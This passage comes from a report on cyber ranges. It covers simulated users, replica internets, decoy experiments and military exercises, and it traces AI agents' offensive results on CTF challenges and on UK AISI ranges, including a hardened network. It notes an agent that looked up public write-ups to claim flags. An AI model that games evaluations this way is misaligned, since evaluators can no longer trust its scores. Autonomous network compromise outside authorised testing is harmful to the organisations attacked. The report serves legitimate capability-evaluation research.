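Timelines also become repetitive without variation. The GHOSTS-inspired Droids framework in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* mixes fixed and random jobs and can run several at once. A profile sets how active a simulated user is, the mix of web and file-server traffic, and how much the timing varies. Simulated attackers use the same building blocks as ordinary users, which should avoid the kind of telltale differences between attacks and background traffic found in the 1999 DARPA data.

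#### Language models choose the next action

The contents of documents and messages are harder to vary than their timing. Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, used generative models to help write conversations and documents that were consistent across a whole company. Consistency matters because an intruder who reads a Tarnbeck manager's email about a contract with a ferry company will expect to find that contract somewhere on the file server.

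Later versions of GHOSTS simulate each character in more detail. CMU SEI's *Animator* generates identities with many categories of personal information. CMU SEI's *Animation Workflows* describes how the software updates them in cycles. Characters have motives, form relationships, learn from each other and revise their beliefs using Bayes' theorem, a rule for adjusting a probability given new evidence. A character may reveal a fact about a colleague on the range's social network, and an attacker can use that fact to write a convincing phishing message.

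In the mode with the most freedom, GHOSTS sends a language model a character's identity and history, and the model returns the character's next action. The client can't carry out some of these actions, but they can still be added to the history used for later decisions. CMU SEI calls the results exceptionally realistic with a powerful model, but "harder to control". It labels this mode, along with model-written chat and social media posts, as early beta software.

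The lack of control matters more in a test than in a training exercise. Suppose a language model plays Tarnbeck's dispatcher, who notices a strange login and changes a password. That is reasonable for an employee, but it could block the red team in one run and not in the next. Staff could record the dispatcher's actions once and replay them as an ordinary timeline. Every attacker would then face the same dispatcher, but one who no longer reacted to anything new.

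### How believable are they?

GHOSTS's developers wanted players to be unable to tell simulated users from real ones, but they did not test this directly. After three exercises in 2017 and 2018, Updyke and colleagues asked participants to rate the exercise's realism from 1 to 5, along with its training value. The team reports high realism scores, and participants who gave higher scores also tended to rate the training as more valuable.

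Only 22 of the 62 participants replied, and they rated the whole exercise, including the story, the staff and the attacks. No comparison group did the same exercise without GHOSTS. The developers first ran the simulated users too fast and slowed them down after feedback in the opening week, so players and observers could evidently notice some faults.

Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) report a more direct measurement in *PHASE*, although it concerns a different program. They trained three neural networks, one for each academic term, on a university's connection logs, which record when each connection happened, how long it lasted and how much data it carried, but not its contents. A panel had labelled desktops and laptops as human, and devices such as printers, servers and thermostats as non-human. The networks classified devices with 94% to 97% accuracy.

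Lamp and colleagues then tested the Human Plugin for Caldera, a tool from the US research organisation MITRE that automates attacks. The plugin simulates users to give the attacks some cover. They ran it on 14 virtual machines with its standard settings and used three models to score each day's traffic from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more meant it looked human. The models' average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31. In mid-afternoon, for example, the simulated users exchanged much less data than people did. When Lamp and colleagues added an hour's break after a random number of tasks, the scores from all three models rose.

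The plugin may not be the only cause of the low scores. It ran on a server version of Linux, and the researchers had removed its Windows tasks. An ordinary laptop also generates plenty of traffic automatically, such as software updates. The models gave considerable weight to the early hours of the morning, when Lamp and colleagues think most of the activity was automatic. The test may therefore have detected differences in the computer as well as in the user's behavior.

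The measurement also covers only what someone watching the network could see. An intruder who reads the files and never studies the traffic might not notice poor timing, but could notice that every document contained the same paragraph, which good timing would not hide. PHASE is therefore more informative about training for network defenders than about how a simulated office looks to an attacker inside it.

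### The replica internet

Simulated users need websites to visit, and attackers need somewhere to run their servers. Connecting the range to the internet would supply both but might let attacks reach outside systems, so many builders make a small replica of the internet instead. The SEI publishes two free tools for this. *TopGen* provides websites, name servers and mail, and *GreyBox* places them behind an imitation of the internet's main routes. Both can run on one computer.

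Suppose the dispatcher at Tarnbeck opens a ferry company's website that the white team has copied:

1. The browser needs the site's numerical address, so it asks a name server. TopGen imitates the whole chain of servers that answers such questions, from the root of the naming system downwards. It even answers at 8.8.8.8, the address of Google's public name server.
2. The request leaves Tarnbeck and enters GreyBox, which runs 69 routers in containers. They use the same protocol as real internet routers to tell each other which addresses they can reach.
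3. Each router offers routes to large blocks of addresses that roughly match its location in the real world, and the links have delays based on real distances. A player who traces the route to a Japanese address will therefore see plausible intermediate stops and a plausible delay.
4. The last router passes the request to TopGen, which holds the addresses of all the imitation sites and recognises which one the browser wants.
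5. TopGen sends back a copied page with a certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity to a browser. A certificate authority invented for the exercise has signed it. The white team installs that authority on the workstations beforehand, since otherwise every secure page would produce a warning.

Copying the pages takes the longest. According to TopGen's documentation, a quick copy from Wikipedia's home page takes an estimated 15 minutes, but a large collection of sites takes several weeks. May (2022), in *Become a Cyber Warrior for Free Courtesy of Uncle Sam*, adds Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and Bitcoin to the list of services. Lincoln Laboratory copies a few pages from each of tens of thousands of sites, and copies other sites deeply enough for simulated users to browse them.

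Copied web pages are not enough to replicate a software repository, because an installation program needs an up-to-date index and the exact files listed in it. TopGen can forward requests for chosen domain names to another server in the exercise, where the white team could keep a working copy of a repository.

#### What gives it away

A player who looks closely can find several kinds of gap:

| Part of the internet | What a player may notice |
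|---|---|
| News and social sites | The pages never change, and the latest story is weeks old |
| Search and online shops | The page looks right but does nothing useful with a query |
| Webmail | The address is Gmail's but the program behind it is different |
| Certificates | Unrelated sites all have certificates from one unknown authority |
| Smaller sites | Nobody copied them, so they do not exist |

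Braje acknowledges the first and third of these. Lincoln Laboratory collected new pages periodically to keep its copies current. It could not obtain Google's or Yahoo's own software, so it used the open-source mail program Zimbra instead. Braje argues that the traffic will differ somewhat but that a user's interactions will be very similar, which is enough for most scenarios. That seems right for background traffic, but Zimbra would not be enough for an attacker who tried to exploit a known feature of Gmail.

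Some gaps are easy to explain within the scenario. A company may well block social media, and a certificate authority that signs for every site often means an employer is inspecting its staff's web traffic. An out-of-date page or a missing search engine is harder to explain. The white team can plan for what the attackers will probably need, but it cannot copy every page that someone might look up after finding an unfamiliar program.

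#### Real names in a closed network

The 2008 iCTF contest used private addresses, which helped protect the real site that shared its target's name. GreyBox and TopGen lack this safeguard because they deliberately use public names and addresses that belong to real organisations. If a range like this were accidentally connected to the internet, an attack on an imitation site could reach the real one.

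Such a connection can exist at several points. TopGen's builders need the internet to copy the sites and must disconnect it afterwards. GreyBox can also be configured to join the replica to a physical network port so that other machines can use it. Someone has to enter the port's name by hand, and an incorrect name could join the replica to the wrong network.

According to GreyBox's documentation, if the host computer keeps an internet connection, the simulated machines get TopGen's answers from 8.8.8.8, while other programs on the same computer reach Google's real server at that address. This is convenient for staff, but anyone who crossed from the replica to the real internet would find the same names and addresses and might not immediately notice the change.

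### Permanent ranges and what companies sell

Locked Shields gives its players two days of attacks a year, but military teams also need to practise in between. The US Defense Department's Persistent Cyber Training Environment is a standing platform for this. SimSpace, which describes itself as the main vendor, claims that the platform supports more than 6,000 members of US Cyber Command's forces and has more than seven regional data centres. Different groups share what SimSpace says is a combined capacity of over 50,000 virtual machines.

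Organisers of an annual exercise can rebuild the network and write a new story each time, but on a permanent range many teams may use the same scenario over several years, and those who have played it can tell others where the weaknesses are. Linking ranges, one use for a platform like ACTING's, can widen the choice of scenarios, though a trainer then has to collect results from simulated users at several sites in a consistent form.

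SimSpace's products are directly connected to the research ranges because Lincoln Laboratory licensed LARIAT to the company. Customers get training as well as a network. SimSpace's *Training Catalog 2Q 2024* (2024) lists challenges and courses for attackers, defenders and mixed "purple" teams, along with crisis-management exercises. Many last an hour or two. A beginner might spend an hour on regular expressions, a notation for finding patterns in text, while a more experienced analyst could spend four hours on a piece of malware. SimSpace also advertises that it has worked for five of the ten largest US financial institutions and on a 2017 exercise across Wall Street.

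These claims show demand, and the military contract suggests that the product works at a large scale, but neither shows that SimSpace's simulated users are convincing or that its customers defend themselves better afterwards. Similarly, NATO CCDCOE names the training company Hack The Box among more than a hundred industry partners for Locked Shields 2026, but that does not show that its training is realistic or effective. AWS quotes a statement that its infrastructure had no downtime during those two days. Reliable hosting is necessary for a good exercise, but it does not show that the exercise was realistic or that participants defended themselves better afterwards.

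Much of the basic software is also free. Besides GHOSTS, TopGen and GreyBox, May lists free SEI tools for building exercises and simulating industrial equipment, banks and card payments. Buyers of a commercial range therefore pay largely for the hosting, the prepared scenarios and the people who maintain both. An organisation that chooses the free tools has to do that work itself, including several weeks of copying websites.

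## What exercises on ranges could and could not show

Researchers have used range exercises as experiments as well as training, because on a range they choose the network, know how each machine is configured and can record every command. After a real break-in, investigators have to reconstruct what the attackers did, and they rarely learn about the attempts that failed.

An experiment needs internal validity, which is the extent to which its result comes from the cause under study. Suppose one red team attacks the fictional haulage company Tarnbeck when its network contains decoy computers, and another attacks it when the network has none. If the second team does better but is also more skilled, the result is poor evidence about decoys. External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the experiment, for example with other attackers or on a working company's network. The high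 scores that detectors achieved on the 1999 DARPA data by reacting to artefacts had little external validity.

Exercises can help with internal validity because everyone works in the same environment. In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked participants in a cyber defence exercise how three factors affected an attacker's chance of running code on a remote machine. The exercise fixed the other relevant factors, so the participants were judging the same situation, but their answers were opinions rather than measurements of attacks.

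Some organisers planned for research from the start. In *Live Fire Exercise*, Geers describes Baltic Cyber Shield, a two-day exercise in May 2010 in which six blue teams defended simulated power companies against 20 attackers. Andersson, Granåsen and colleagues (2011) write in *Exploratory Sequential Data Analysis of a Cyber Defence Exercise* that one aim was to find out how researchers could study the attack and defence of critical infrastructure.

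### Predicting which machines attackers will take

Companies usually have more known vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they need to know which matter most. Many rate the severity of each flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and researchers have proposed ways to combine these ratings into one score for a whole computer. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) compared such scores with the attacks recorded in an international exercise with more than 100 participants. If the scores measured how easy a machine was to break into, attackers should have needed less time for machines with worse scores. Across 34 successful break-ins, Holm and colleagues found no strong correlation between the time taken and any of the scores.

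The exercise supplied the times, which a company could seldom establish after a real attack. But with only 34 break-ins, a moderate relationship could go undetected. The ratings also reflect how much harm a flaw could do, so a high score does not necessarily mean the flaw is quick to exploit.

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested a more detailed kind of prediction. An attack graph shows how an attacker could combine weaknesses, for instance by using a flaw in a web server to reach a file server behind it. The program MulVAL builds these graphs from a description of the network and a list of vulnerabilities, usually from an automatic scanner.

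The range had more than a thousand virtual machines, including 199 targets spread over eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of security specialists, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, attacked the targets for 48 hours in November 2012. They used only public tools and known exploits to look for hidden secret keys. They logged 134 break-in attempts and took full control of 40 machines.

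| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the attackers fully controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take a machine that MulVAL had classed as safe as to take one that it had not. Sommestad and Sandström could work out why because they had the attackers' logs and a full description of the network. The attackers took 34 machines that MulVAL had classed as safe, all through vulnerabilities that the scanner had missed. Adding those vulnerabilities by hand corrected only 7 of the predictions. The other 27 were still wrong because MulVAL was built on the assumption that a network attack gives the attacker only limited rights, whereas these attacks gave full control at once.

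The 74 machines that MulVAL classed as vulnerable but the attackers did not compromise are harder to interpret. The attackers tried and failed to compromise some of them, and scanned others but found nothing worth trying. Another team, or the same teams with another week, might have compromised some of them.

The range also differed from an ordinary company. It had no custom-built applications or large business systems. Some machines had gone ten years without updates so that the attackers would have something to attack and the researchers would get enough data. The simulated users clicked every link and opened every attachment, although their routines were taken from the records of 17 real office workers.

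Sommestad and Sandström reply that old, well-known flaws should have made MulVAL's predictions better. Their argument is convincing for the attacks that MulVAL missed, but it does not make the 29% a good estimate for other networks, because that figure depends on how many weak machines the builders included.

### The Tularosa experiments

When an exercise has only a few teams, researchers can't easily separate the effect of a defence from the skill of the people who face it. The Tularosa experiments dealt with this by recruiting more than 130 professional red-team members. Each worked alone for a day on a copy of the same network.

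In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues tested decoys, which are fake computers that answer a network scan much as real ones would but that nobody can break into. The network had 50 real systems, half running Windows and half Linux, and some participants also faced 50 decoys. Separately, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network. This made four conditions, including one with a warning but no decoys.

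The network had no real users. To make it look as if people used it, the researchers created 130 user accounts, added files and had staff generate log entries. They left out flags because a flag might have shown which machines were real, and false flags on the decoys would have rewarded people for attacking the decoys. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019), which discusses the same experiment, argues more generally that CTF contests are not enough to measure how attackers think and behave.

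Leaving out flags made success harder to measure. The researchers had to infer it from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and the participants' own reports, and some participants were unsure when they had finished. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the first day's results for 123 people. One measure was the use of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that would have worked on several of the real machines. They counted these attacks by replaying the recorded traffic through an intrusion detector.

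| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys made less progress on several measures. All of them also set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, which would have given a defender an early warning. The evidence that decoys reduced data theft is weaker. The researchers found that 13 participants without decoys took valuable files, compared with 6 who faced decoys. They call the difference significant in their summary, but the test result fell just short of the usual threshold.

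The design has one weakness in internal validity. The researchers ran participants in sessions of up to ten and usually assigned everyone in a session to the same condition, so anything unusual about one session could have affected a large part of one group. They used the same proctors and a standard script throughout to reduce this risk.

#### Where the range may have shaped the results

Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned touched their first one after an average of 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning sent people hunting for the deception. They also acknowledge that some participants may have been less cautious because they faced no consequences. A spy who could lose months of work might well slow down after the same warning, so this result is one of the least likely to transfer to real attacks.

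Warning participants about deception when the network had no decoys had no statistically significant effect on their performance. Some participants did blame deception that did not exist, and one reported spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect to the tidiness of the simulated network. A working network is full of odd settings and users who ignore the rules, and a suspicious attacker can mistake these for traps. An earlier pilot study on a working network suggested that warnings do affect attackers there.

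Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had already raised this problem when they described the design in 2019, so the explanation was not invented later to explain away a disappointing result. But the experiment could not confirm it, because that would have required a second network identical to the first except for added realistic mess.

Participants also had little time. More than half said their usual engagements lasted a week or longer, and most normally worked in groups of two or three. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. A team with two weeks might have done better, but the decoys were simple, and commercial products that let an attacker appear to break in might be harder to recognise.

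### Exercises that stop short of damage

An exercise on a working network avoids relying on an unrealistic replica, but the red team can't be allowed to wreck it. The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has dealt with this conflict for more than twenty years. In fiscal year 2003, Congress told the office to evaluate the security of military networks every year. It does this mainly during the large training exercises of the armed services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

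According to DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*, red teams in these exercises were mostly limited to getting into networks and copying information. The officers in charge usually stopped them from using that information to affect the exercise. For example, a red team might be allowed to copy a supply schedule but not to change it so that fuel went to the wrong port. Some exercises that year allowed some data manipulation and denial of service.

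If these limits make attackers stop once they reach a logistics system, DOT&E learns that the system is vulnerable, but not whether deliveries would have failed or whether staff would have noticed and switched to paper. The people being trained may conclude that the attack did no harm. DOT&E repeatedly warned that this gives them a false sense of security.

In 2011, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the combatant commands to test their critical missions under realistic attack within three years. Ten years later, DOT&E's fiscal year 2022 report, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, found that realistic effects were still "seldom permitted". DOT&E therefore had only limited data on whether forces could continue their missions against an advanced attacker.

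The officers were cautious because they worried about disrupting the other training, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, the report for 2021. A large exercise cost between $8 million and $18 million, according to DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity*, and a commander who has gathered thousands of people to practise moving troops will not want the network to fail at the start.

Restrictions on the attackers also make a successful defence hard to interpret. In at least two commands in 2022, red teams could not break in or move around even after being given access to the network. DOT&E credits the commands with hardening their networks, but its report also lists short attack times, limited tools and unrealistic rules of engagement among the red teams' general problems. A real attacker might therefore have got further.

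DOT&E had been trying for several years to give red teams more time than the week or two of an ordinary exercise, so it also funded teams that worked on some commands' networks all year. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, covering fiscal year 2016, reports that these teams found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. This is good evidence that short exercises make attackers look weaker than they are. But DOT&E also describes the short exercises as less realistic in general, so the extra time may not explain all of the difference.

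The 2016 report also suggests that ranges may be the only acceptable place for red teams to do everything an advanced state attacker would do. A test planner may therefore have to choose between a real network, where the red team must hold back, and a replica, where it can do real damage. The replica is better for finding out what happens after a critical server fails, provided it includes the people and work that depend on the server.

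### Which way the distortions point

Some artificial features of an exercise make attacks look easier than they would be in reality, and others make them look harder.

| Feature of the exercise | Attack looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted or very old flaws | Easier | There are more ways in than at a typical company |
| Simulated users who open everything | Easier | Phishing always works |
| No active defender | Easier | Nobody disconnects a machine or resets a stolen password |
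| No penalty for noise | Easier | Attackers can scan every machine and repeat failed attacks |
| Hours or days instead of weeks | Harder | Attackers have little time to explore or prepare |
| An unfamiliar network | Harder | Attackers have not studied the organisation beforehand |
| Public tools only, or working alone | Harder | Attackers lack their usual software and colleagues |
| Narrow scope | Harder | The rules exclude routes or effects that a real attacker would use |

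The Tularosa network had no human defenders, a gap that some later ranges for AI agents shared. Attackers also worked alone and had only a day on each network. The results therefore overstate what attackers could do in some ways and understate it in others. Nobody has measured the size of these errors, and there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

Correcting only one error can make an estimate worse. Suppose the white team adds a blue team to Tarnbeck but still gives the attackers only eight hours. The attackers have to scan quickly and try many passwords, and the defenders soon notice. A real intruder could spread the same work over two months. The exercise originally made attacks look too easy because nobody was watching, and now it may make them look too hard because the attackers have to rush.

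Some features of a range can favour either attackers or defenders. A tidy network has fewer forgotten passwords for attackers to find, but also fewer distractions. Attackers know from a flag that there is something worth finding, but pursuing it can lead them to skip damage that a real criminal would have done. Unfamiliarity with the network can also hurt defenders, which is why they get a familiarisation period before Locked Shields.

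### Whether comparisons transfer

Researchers who use ranges reasonably reply to these objections that the absolute success rate may be wrong, but a comparison between two conditions can still be right because both share the same artificial features. Suppose 60 of 100 attackers reach Tarnbeck's customer database when there are no decoys, and 30 of another 100 reach it when there are. The 60% rate is probably much too high for a real company, because Tarnbeck's passwords were planted, but the finding that decoys reduce attackers' success could still hold.

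This works only if the artificial features don't change the effect of the decoys, and they might. Decoys are good at catching people who scan the whole network, and attackers scan more freely when there is no penalty for noise. The same decoys may be much less effective against an intruder who logs in quietly with a stolen password and visits two machines. A range without defenders can also understate the value of decoys, because an alarm there has no consequences, whereas at a real company it could end the attack.

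The Tularosa comparison between networks with and without decoys holds up fairly well by this standard, because the networks were otherwise the same, the groups were large and several measures pointed the same way. In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) concludes from a series of experiments that deception works against experienced red-team members. That is a fair reading of the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect on a real network remains uncertain because of the two biases just described.

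The comparison between warned and unwarned participants is much less reliable. If suspicion of deception depends on oddities in the network, a range without them changes the effect the researchers wanted to measure, even if both groups use the same network.

In the attack-graph test, the comparison between "possible" and "impossible" machines depends heavily on one Windows flaw from 2008. The scanner missed it, and the attackers used it to take 24 of the 40 machines they took over. The builders had made the 199 machines from 88 templates, so the same weakness could recur many times. If half of those 24 machines had been patched and then survived, the attackers would have taken about 18% of the "impossible" machines instead of 29%, and the threefold difference would have shrunk without any change in MulVAL. The mistaken assumption about the attackers' rights is a more dependable finding, because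 it is built into MulVAL and would cause errors on any network with similar flaws.

Organisers often plant serious flaws so that attackers have something to do, which could also have weakened Holm and colleagues' comparison between severity scores and attack times. If most machines in the exercise had equally serious flaws, their scores would have differed too little to predict attack times, even if such scores are useful when flaws vary more in severity.

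In its 2020 report, DOT&E also compares commands, and states that those which regularly train under cyberattack are better at keeping their missions going, with fewer losses. These are real commands on real networks, so external validity is less of a concern. But nobody assigned the commands to train more or less often, and those that volunteer for difficult exercises may already have had better staff or more interested leaders. DOT&E was also describing the benefits of its own programme.

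Comparing commands in an exercise cannot show how they differ on an outcome that the rules exclude. If a red team may copy the supply schedule but not change it, the exercise will record no failed deliveries, however well or poorly a command is defended.

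## AI agents move from CTF challenges to ranges, 2023 to 2026

In an exercise with people, researchers usually observe a few teams making one attempt each. An AI agent can attack the same network many times if the network resets automatically and nobody has to referee. In 2023, capture-the-flag challenges met those conditions better than any range did.

### Why CTF challenges came first

AISI, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, often receives a new model shortly before its release, so it has little time to report on the risks. According to Ghanem, many evaluations in 2023 still consisted of asking a model questions and grading its answers. AISI started with CTF challenges instead. A program can grade these challenges, so testers can run hundreds of attempts without reading them all.

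Public challenges also came with human results, since contest records showed how long the first successful team had taken. Ghanem gives this as a reason why Cybench, a benchmark that uses public challenges, is useful. But these times come from the fastest of many teams, so they may be well below what an ordinary expert would need.

AISI later built a more formal measure on the same idea. It estimated how long a human expert would take on each task in a suite of narrow cyber challenges, timing people on more than a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, puts this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by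 February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months.

### How the challenges ran out

The measure soon approached its limit. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a length for them.

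The research organisation RAND saw a similar change on its own challenges. In an earlier RAND study, people with up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

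The retest used newer models, and they acted directly instead of advising a person who had to understand and carry out the advice. It can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also had a problem familiar from older ranges, because one model used progress that another model had left on a target. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can exploit systems that somebody has already broken into. It also means that the target had not returned to its starting state, so that attempt was cheaper and quicker than it should have been.

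Players' published solutions cause a different error, because a model may have read the answer in training or may find it online during the test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. The best run collected 19 flags, and a program that checks only the flag string would have accepted them all. But the agent had looked up public write-ups, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags as its own work.

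AISI commissioned its own challenges, which had no published solutions, even before it adapted public ones. But new challenges also have no contest record, so AISI had to find people to attempt them.

Private challenges still left out much of what an intruder does. Besides the flat networks and the reliance on Linux, Ghanem says they lacked convincing false leads and defensive monitoring. An intruder on a company network spends a lot of time searching dull material and backtracking. Contest designers leave this out because it would bore players, but Ghanem considers it one of the most useful things to measure, since models and people may differ a good deal in how well they do it at scale.

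*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, describes models that can write code or analyse a network but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular therefore built a benchmark from complete scenarios, each represented as an attack tree that records what an attacker must have done before each step becomes possible. Testers can then see where in the operation a model stopped. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyScenarioBench and on both of Irregular's other suites. On one of those two, which uses current products with no planted weakness, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%.

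### Why AISI built its own ranges

Ranges had existed for decades, but the ones that AISI looked at did not suit its purpose. Some suited older kinds of AI. In CybORG and similar environments, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for the ones that work, a method called reinforcement learning. It usually chooses from a fixed list of moves in a simplified network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that such lists don't carry over to real systems, and that the simulated networks have at most tens of machines and lack the account management and monitoring of a real company. CybORG can also run in emulation, which is more realistic. But a language-model agent can type any command, and a fixed list would remove the choices that its testers want to observe.

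Most other ranges existed to train people. Ghanem found that these often demonstrate one weakness and leave the player in little doubt about what to try next. Some tools can generate a range from a set of weaknesses, but the parts seldom fit together as they would in a real company. At Tarnbeck, the fictional haulage firm, a document on the file server might describe how the development segment works, and an attacker could use it hours later. Someone has to design connections like this across the whole network.

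AISI installed a hypervisor on powerful physical servers and nested the range's virtual machines inside it. This gave the builders close control of the network and let them run unpatched software fairly safely. Adding imitation firewalls to the containers AISI already used for CTF challenges would not have solved the containers' problems with Windows and monitoring. The security company SpecterOps supplied some of the scarce expertise, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's thanks for its help in designing and building the ranges.

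Ghanem explained that AISI gave the agent a foothold at the start because there are many ways to get one, and AISI was more interested in what an agent could do afterwards. The ranges did not test whether an agent could trick an employee.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, which imitates a company network, and Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. The Last Ones has four subnets, about 20 hosts and a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

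AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which scored higher on both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones: complete runs | Cooling Tower: complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 steps | None |
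| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10; average of 22 steps | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83% for 6 successes in 10, and from 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. These intervals overlap so much that the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself that the newer Mythos Preview was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 28%.

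Counting completed steps gives testers more information than counting complete runs, because each run yields a number from 0 to 32 instead of a pass or a fail. The six-step difference between the averages for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview is therefore easier to trust than a comparison of their complete runs. However, the steps vary in difficulty, so a model that gets stuck on the twelfth might have been able to do the next twenty.

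On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck on the ordinary office computing that comes before the industrial equipment, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The results therefore gave little evidence of whether either model could interfere with a control system. When a range has a single chain of steps, testers can't assess a model on the steps after the one where it gets stuck unless they also start some runs further along.

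A model's score on The Last Ones also depends on its token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

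By the summer of 2026, newer models had again outperformed earlier ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

All these results come from networks with planted weaknesses, no active defenders and no defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It did not extend that conclusion to well-defended systems, and it said that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

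### A hardened range that fell on first use

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next major range, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. The main difference from The Last Ones, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is that nobody planted a route in Zero Energy for the attacker to find.

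The network had three separately managed Windows domains, for corporate, management and research systems. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and security software blocked suspicious programs. The agent's only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it received no advice on how to do it.

| Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
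|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Although the runs were few, they leave little doubt about the two newer models, since 12 successes in 12 give an interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

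GPT-5.6 Sol had led the field on The Last Ones only months before, so Zero Energy clearly required more than that range did. According to AISI, the two Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because their designers had left easier ways in, which gave models less reason to do research.

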